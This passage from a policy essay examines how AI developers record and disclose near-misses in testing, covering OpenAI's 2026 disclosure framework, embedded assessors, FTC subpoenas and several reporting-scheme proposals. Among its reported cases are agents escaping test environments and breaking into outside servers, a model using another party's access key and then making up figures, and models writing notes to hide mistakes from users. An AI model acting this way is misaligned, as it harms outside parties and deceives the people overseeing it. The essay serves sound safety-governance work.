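| AISI | 3 days | within a week | 7 days | no harm found |
| Services Australia | 54 days | 30 days | 44 days | yes |
| OpenAI's failed stop | 15 minutes | no victim reported | within 6 days | none reported |

The table's count for Hugging Face starts at the break-in on 11 July, not at the warnings that OpenAI missed. Outsiders waited about eight weeks if the count starts at the first sighting of the message board in late May.

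In most of the cases with victims, more time passed before discovery than after it. A legal deadline that starts at discovery, as in California, would not shorten the time before discovery. It could even discourage companies from searching old transcripts, because they might find events they would then have to report. OpenAI and Anthropic did search, and most of what outsiders know about the older events comes from those reviews.

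The security alerts were much faster. AISI noticed its incident from the agent's network traffic, and OpenAI noticed the September event while it was still happening. Alerts during a test can limit the damage, but they cover only the behaviour their designers thought of, so a developer also needs to search afterwards for what they missed.

### Tens of thousands of episodes

By late September, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes in which models had done something an outside evaluator would consider a problem, according to unnamed sources cited in *Scoop*, Mills's (2026) report for Axios. The sources expected the total to grow. Most of the episodes were not known to have caused real-world harm.

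The total includes very different events:

- attempts to get around a safeguard that failed, as well as attempts that succeeded;
- events during internal tests and events in the real world;
- misbehaviour in tests designed to provoke it.

Misbehaviour that a test was designed to provoke is a test result, not a near-miss. For example, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5.5 tried to leave its test environment in 1.5% of runs in one experiment, but Anthropic had designed the task so that the model could solve it only by leaving.

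Incident counts also depend on the number of tests, and developers carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs or more. A company that saw something unexpected in 2% of 500,000 runs would have 10,000 episodes to review. As with minor reports at a nuclear plant, the total alone does not show how dangerous the work is. Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts found only four incidents of the most serious kind, but that search covered a much narrower category than the Axios figure.

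Companies also decide how to classify their own events, which makes their counts hard to compare. According to Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026), OpenAI disclosed on 25 September that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with US government websites, including two run by the Securities and Exchange Commission, but it did not consider any of these interactions a breach. The same day, it confirmed 53 cases in which user-supplied images had ended up on public image-hosting sites.

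### OpenAI's disclosure framework

On 4 September, a group of outside researchers reported that AI agents had left roughly 17,000 posts on an almost abandoned German wiki for software developers. The next day, OpenAI acknowledged that the agents were its own and that it had not disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Its leaders had reportedly known for weeks. The company said it was "past time" to define standards for sharing such events and promised a framework within weeks, as The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* reported.

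OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* on 16 September, with reports on six cases. "Misalignment" roughly means behaviour that departs from a model's intended goals, instructions or safety limits. OpenAI wrote that the industry had no framework with explicit standards for disclosing such cases, and that its own disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal", as quoted in TheWrap's *OpenAI Shares 6 'Concerning' Incidents Involving Its AI Models*.

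Any employee can flag a case. Safety and alignment staff then investigate and decide whether to publish it. They place it in one of three tracks, described in Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*:

| Track | Target for publication |
|---|---|
| Ready to disclose | 6 business days |
| Needs a minor investigation | 12 business days |
| Needs a larger investigation, for example because it affects others | no fixed date |

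These targets are much shorter than the delays in the first six reports. OpenAI discovered at least two of those cases on 25 May, 114 days before publishing them, according to the dates in Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*. In one of the two, a model used somebody else's access key without permission, then made up the figures it needed when it still could not find them. In another case, discovered in July, models wrote instructions to themselves to hide mistakes from the user.

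OpenAI's planned reports on events like these are the closest thing to public near-miss reports that a large AI developer has promised to publish regularly. OpenAI intends to publish them even before it can fully explain or prevent the behaviour, so other developers can look for the same problem sooner. But its staff select the cases. OpenAI cautioned that the reports are not evidence of how often misalignment occurs, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026).

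The third track is the weakest part of the framework. OpenAI said that the Hugging Face incident would have gone there, and the Australian breach belongs there too, since both had outside victims. OpenAI knew about the Australian breach when it released the framework but left it out of the first six reports. In such cases, it aims to publish an initial notice "as soon as possible". A fixed deadline for the first warning to a victim would still allow a long investigation if a complex case needed one.

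OpenAI hopes to develop more objective criteria with other developers, outside researchers and regulators, and is working on ways to report incidents to the US government, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. Anthropic has also announced that it will regularly publish what it learns about its models' behaviour, with criteria for what to report and when. Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI disclosed incidents months after they happened.

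### Assessors inside the companies

Outside reviewers can check a company's account only if they can see its records. METR's first agreement with Anthropic after the incidents ran for eight weeks and could be extended. It gave METR access to transcripts from outside the incident period and allowed Anthropic's staff to share confidential information with METR.

Both companies later let assessors work inside their organisations. On 15 October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff had access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask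 them to delay publication.

An assessor of this kind could have helped in June, when OpenAI's on-call staff let a test continue. With access to both the May observation and the June alert, and no responsibility for finishing the test, the assessor might have connected the two. This would depend on the agreed scope, because an assessor studying one model may never see the security team's alerts.

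The right to publish also matters for other developers. METR works inside both companies, so it is well placed to notice if the same fault appears at each. But the details may be confidential, so METR may have to wait for a published report before warning one company about a problem it found at the other.

### The FTC's subpoenas

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can demand records that a company has not chosen to share. In mid-October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in an investigation of possible violations of consumer protection law. CBS News reported that the FTC asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported that later that month the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

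The FTC is relying on its existing power to investigate unfair or deceptive practices. It could, for example, compare what a company told customers about its safeguards with what its staff wrote after a test. An accident investigation, by contrast, looks for causes so that others can avoid them. The FTC has not made the documents public, so other developers have not yet learned anything from them about preventing incidents.

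The inquiry may also make staff more cautious about what they write in near-miss reports. But a company with no record of a known problem would have little evidence that it had acted responsibly. Anthropic has said the investigation could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models.

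## Should AI developers record and share near-misses before release?

In the United States, a developer that finds alarming behaviour in a test usually has no legal duty to disclose it if no harm follows, according to CNA's *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*. Even an incident with a real victim may not have to be reported. California officials said that the break-in at Hugging Face fell below the state's reporting threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. Companies therefore still decide how, when and what to report, as *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) observed at the end of November.

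That may change. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a test agent had filed 20 incomplete visa applications with the US State Department. The agent's task was to fill in a practice form, but when that form did not load, it found the real one. The department processed none of the applications. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), the White House's AI task force then said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a reporting process. To cover incidents like the visa applications, that process would have to include events that cause no serious harm.

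### From voluntary sharing to a 24-hour deadline

The Frontier Model Forum, the main industry body, argues in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) that voluntary sharing generally suits near-misses and precursors better than formal reporting does. Its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum uses "incident reporting" for a formal notice to government about an event that crosses a defined threshold, and "information sharing" for a continuous and mostly voluntary exchange. It says that broad legal triggers would bury serious reports under trivial ones, and that companies would tell each other less if warning a competitor could create a duty to tell the regulator.

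The Forum's members have had a sharing agreement since March 2025. It covers flaws in models and their safeguards, threats such as attempts to steal a model, and dangerous capabilities. Recipients may use the information only for safety and security. The Forum says the first year led to concrete improvements at member firms, but gives no examples.

The events of 2026 suggest that private sharing is not enough on its own. OpenAI's public disclosure in July prompted Anthropic to search its own records, which 16 months of private sharing had not done. Part of the problem was that OpenAI's own staff had not understood the warning, so the company could not pass it on.

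Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, would require developers to report many near-misses within 24 hours of discovering them. Ortega, of the testing organisation Apollo Research, wants each developer to first write a "national security case", a structured argument that a system does not pose an unacceptable threat, with evidence for each claim. Any event that weakens a claim would then count as an incident. For example, if a developer has claimed that its model cannot help an amateur attack the electricity grid, but then finds the model coaching an amateur through such an attack, it must report this even if the attack fails. A government agency could then investigate and order other developers to change their safeguards too.

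Ortega points out that American rules for nuclear power, aviation and biological laboratories also cover events that cause no harm. In 2024, a Connecticut nuclear plant notified the Nuclear Regulatory Commission that its secondary containment had not worked for eight hours, although there was no sign that the core was about to melt.

Ortega's definition is practical because staff can compare an event with a document instead of arguing about what might have happened. But a company that claims little in that document will have few events to report. Ortega admits this and suggests that the agency review each case and insist on some broad claims. The proposal covers only systems that the public can use, though Ortega notes that developers could in principle also write cases for internal deployment.

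In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues at Stanford (2025) would at first require companies to report only severe, narrowly defined events and let them report lesser ones voluntarily. They compared 11 reporting systems and concluded that companies need a reason to report honestly, such as protection from penalties unless they were wilfully negligent, or access to pooled data from the rest of the industry. They also warn that a count of reports means little if nobody knows how often people used the model. Developers can largely avoid that problem in testing because they can count their own test runs. The Stanford scheme, like Ortega's, is for systems already in use.

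The AI Incident Reporting Act, which Republican congressman Nathaniel Moran introduced in June 2026, comes closer to covering the testing stage. It would give developers of the most capable models seven days to report certain discoveries to the Department of Commerce, according to the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. These discoveries include a model's attempts to evade human oversight or resist shutdown, so a failed attempt could count.

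### Seven choices

Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, divide the design of an incident reporting scheme into seven choices. They looked at nine industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare.

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Policy goal | learning about safety, or holding companies responsible for harm |
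| Who reports, and to whom | companies, their staff, users, victims, outsiders, governments |
| Type of incident | safety, security or rights |
| How far the risk has developed | a hazard, a hazard exposed to the outside world, a near-miss, or harm |
| Enforcement | voluntary or mandatory |
| Anonymity of the reporter | open, confidential or anonymous |
| What happens next | information sharing, disclosure, audit or regulatory action |

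Wei and Heim show that some options work badly together, though they do not recommend one combination. A system built for learning needs people to volunteer their mistakes, and few will do that if whoever receives the report can fine them, so systems rarely pursue both learning and accountability. Most near-miss systems are voluntary, and they found general agreement that nobody should be punished for reporting their own near-miss.

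Voluntary systems can also fail because too few companies join. The US rail regulator copied aviation's confidential system and had NASA run it, but only 23 of about 800 railroads joined. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would join more readily. The companies compete hard, and the industry has almost no labour unions, which help to run some of aviation's other reporting programmes.

Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) argue for outside scrutiny in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*. "Normalization of deviance" is the sociologist Diane Vaughan's term for what happened before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Engineers had seen erosion in the booster rockets' seals for years, and each safe flight made the next one easier to approve. Barkett and colleagues describe four causes: pressure to deliver, false assurance from past success, an organisation that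 keeps information from the people who could act on it, and weakening outside oversight. They want developers to investigate odd model behaviour as a possible warning and to report safety findings externally. They also want an anonymous, blame-free reporting channel.

Their evidence that AI companies are drifting this way is thin. They concede that the same facts also fit companies learning under difficult conditions, and that clear proof tends to come only after a disaster. But OpenAI's decision in June to let a test continue because nothing had broken is uncomfortably close to the pattern.

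### Surprises in a test that is meant to provoke them

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. Critics of the comparison say that AI is software, changes faster, comes mostly from private companies and is hard to monitor. Hatz replies that the comparison can help even where the two fields differ, because it is useful to learn that a nuclear policy would not work for AI. Much of that literature concerns weapons and treaties. The comparison with commissioning is narrower, and each objection to it needs a separate answer.

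One objection is that developers test models by trying to make them misbehave, so a law requiring a report on every successful hack would produce only uninformative reports.

American nuclear rules exempt reactor trips from reporting if they were part of a planned test, and AI rules could do likewise. Before a run, a developer's staff would write down which behaviour they want to provoke, which systems the agent may touch and when they will stop. The exemption would then cover an agent that hacks a practice server, but not one that uses the same technique on a stranger's server.

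Setting limits before a test works well for a model's actions, but less well for signs of what it might do later. An engineer can measure how far a seal has eroded, but Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that the line between a worrying anomaly and normal behaviour is often unclear in AI. Nobody can write a limit in advance for a model's mid-task remark that it may be under observation. Such remarks belong in an internal log, where staff can look for patterns. A developer could also write its limits so loosely that nothing falls outside them, so an outsider should read them before the test.

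### No equivalent of fuel loading

American nuclear rules become stricter when a reactor is loaded with fuel, but an AI model has no equivalent date. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) says that companies use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before release. It gives the example of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had for at least six weeks before announcing it. Some models, like the prototype in the Hugging Face break-in, are never released to the public.

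This is a good reason not to make the duty depend on a model's release. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) similarly points out that the reports companies publish alongside a new model can leave out internal work unrelated to that model. It describes regular reports on all internal use as a fuller alternative.

For near-misses, the duty could start when a model can first affect something outside the test, such as by running commands on a networked computer. That moment comes early, and engineers can identify it because someone has to grant the access. This starting point would miss dangers that need no tools, such as a model persuading an employee to do something unwise. But most of the events disclosed in 2026 began with an agent that had tools and more access than its testers intended.

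### Too many records, and too little in common

Anthropic's review covered 481 million transcripts, and no regulator could read even a small part of a collection that size. The Frontier Model Forum and Wei and Heim both warn that low reporting thresholds can overwhelm the people who receive the reports, as has happened in drug trials.

However, a duty to record does not have to be a duty to send. Suppose a developer makes 500,000 test runs a month and its software flags 1% of them:

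- 500,000 runs produce 5,000 flags.
- At ten minutes each, reviewing the flags takes about 830 hours, or roughly five full-time employees.
- If one flag in 50 is a real near-miss, the log gains 100 entries.
- If one entry in 20 could matter to another company, the developer sends out five reports.

Nuclear plants filter reports in the same way. Wei and Heim describe how lower levels of a reporting system can pass on only the information that others can use.

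The first step, searching the transcripts, is the weak point because a search can miss events, as Anthropic's first one did. Developers could check their search software by hiding a few known incidents among the transcripts and counting how many it finds. They also have to be willing to search. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer partial credit for treating near-misses as a reason to widen its monitoring, but criticised it for waiting to notice them instead of searching for them.

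Another worry is that the reports would be useless to other developers. Two reactors of the same design have the same valve in the same place, so a fault found in one is relevant to the other. AI companies train their models separately, so a competitor may learn nothing from hearing about strange behavior that one model developed in training.

Many of the causes of the 2026 near-misses lay in the tests, not the models. Agents had internet access that their testers did not know about, or tasks that nobody could solve within the rules. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, note that after OpenAI's disclosure, other firms quickly found similar incidents they had not previously discovered or disclosed. A good report would therefore describe the test set-up separately from the model's behaviour, because other companies can check their own set-ups the same day.

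A near-miss at a small laboratory may be as instructive as one at OpenAI, but most reporting proposals would leave it out. Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that reporting should extend beyond the most advanced models. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available models running on local computers could power a worm that adapts as it spreads.

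### Secrets, lawsuits and fewer tests

A criminal might learn from a near-miss report how to get past a safeguard, or a competitor might learn how a company trains its models. In many cases, developers can share the useful lesson, such as "check that the test network is really closed", without revealing either.

A near-miss is hard to share when explaining its lesson would also show others how to repeat it, for example when an agent escapes through an unknown flaw in common software. Security researchers customarily tell the software's maker about such a flaw first, as OpenAI did in July 2026, and publish once a fix exists.

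Lawyers have another reason to favor silence, because a company that writes "our agent entered another firm's server" has produced evidence against itself. The FTC has already subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. Fear of legal consequences affects what people write down. Wei and Heim cite a survey in which 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports. They also cite research suggesting that firms may deliberately keep fewer documents when they expect a lawsuit.

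Legislators could make near-miss reports inadmissible in court. A victim could still sue over the conduct described in a report and use the test transcripts as evidence, since these exist whether or not the company files a report. If the protection covered existing records attached to a report, a company could hide any embarrassing file by attaching it. The protection should also exclude deliberate wrongdoing, as similar protections for American pilots and Danish air traffic controllers do.

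The last objection is that a company can avoid reporting problems by not looking for them. If each discovery brings paperwork and perhaps a fine, managers may order fewer tests, choose easier ones or leave old transcripts unread.

There is some evidence that compulsory reporting improves behaviour. Wei and Heim cite a finding that complaints of identity theft fell by about 10% when American states required companies to report data breaches to the state attorney general. But many testing events are found only because somebody looked for them, whereas companies often learn of data breaches without looking.

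The nuclear industry's answer to this objection does not carry over to AI. A reactor crew cannot avoid near-misses by skipping a test, because the plant cannot pass the next hold point without the result. In most places, AI developers face no similar requirement. A duty to report near-misses would therefore work better alongside a minimum programme of tests, and each developer should state how many test runs it made and how many transcripts it searched. Developers should be penalised for concealing near-misses, not for having them.

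### A mistyped address

This invented case shows how a three-tier scheme could work. A developer is testing whether an unreleased agent can break into a practice server. On Monday night an engineer mistypes an address range in the firewall settings, which opens the test to the internet. The agent looks for the practice server and finds a public library's web server instead. It tries one common default password, which the server rejects, and moves on. On Tuesday at 9 a.m. an employee notices an unfamiliar address in the records.

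Nothing has happened to the library, but only because it had changed its password.

| | Internal log | Confidential sharing | Notice to the regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | any event outside the written limits of the test | another company could have the same fault | an agent tries to enter or change an outside system without permission, even if it fails |
| Deadline | end of the day | 7 days after discovery | 72 hours for a short notice, 30 days for a full report |
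| Recipient | the safety team and any outside assessor in the company | a neutral body with no power to punish, which warns other developers and testers | the national AI regulator |
| Protection | no discipline for honest mistakes | the body removes the company's name, and recipients may use the report only for safety | courts cannot use the report as evidence, and only late or false reports bring a fine |

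By Tuesday evening the employee has saved the transcript, the firewall settings and the agent's instructions in the internal log. The employee also notes in the entry that the agent would have got in if the default password had still been in place. The safety team stops every test that uses the same settings, and nobody may restart them until a second person has checked the connection. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists the weak link between reporting and mitigation as a limit of current practice, and this rule connects the two for at least one fault. The developer also phones the library the same day so that the library can check its own records.

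A search of older runs turns up two more in which the connection was open but the agent never left the practice server, and both stay in the log.

The engineer had been editing a template from an outside testing company. The template made the mistake easy, and other developers use it too. The developer confidentially sends the neutral body one page that describes the fault, how to check for it and, briefly, what the agent did. The page leaves out the library's name and all details of the model. Wei and Heim's findings suggest keeping this body separate from the regulator, as in aviation, where NASA collects the reports and the FAA regulates.

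Because the agent tried a password on somebody else's computer, the developer has until Friday at 9 a.m. to send the regulator a few lines on what happened, whether it has stopped and whether the library knows. If the agent had only loaded the library's home page, the case would have ended with confidential sharing. The Frontier Model Forum warns that short deadlines produce unreliable reports if they require a finished analysis. Here the analysis can wait for the 30-day report, and Moran's bill also allows later additions to a first report.

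The proposals would treat the library case differently. The Frontier Model Forum would not require a notice. Its members' agreement could cover the agent's attempt to log in as a dangerous capability, but it might not cover a warning about the confusing firewall template, which is neither a flaw in a model nor a threat to one.

Under Ortega's definition, extended to testing, the answer depends on what the developer had claimed. If it had stated in its case that test agents could not reach the internet, it would have to notify the government by Wednesday morning. If it had claimed only that the model could not carry out a major cyberattack, one failed password would hardly weaken the case. Gailmard and colleagues would probably leave the report voluntary, at least at first, because the event was not severe. Under Moran's bill, the answer would depend on whether the agent had tried to evade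 oversight, and the developer could reply that the agent had only used a connection that staff had left open.

Barkett and colleagues would probably worry most about the internal log. If this was the fortieth unfamiliar address that year and the first 39 had come to nothing, the team might regard such alerts as routine and restart the tests on Tuesday afternoon. To prevent this, Barkett and colleagues propose giving any objection a written answer and a route to senior staff that bypasses the managers responsible for the release date.

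The case for a compulsory notice is clearer if two other developers have made the same mistake with the same template, and each has seen only one rejected password and no damage. A voluntary channel would connect the three cases only if all three companies thought theirs worth reporting. A regulator that received all three notices could ask the testing company to correct its template before an agent found a library that had kept the default password.
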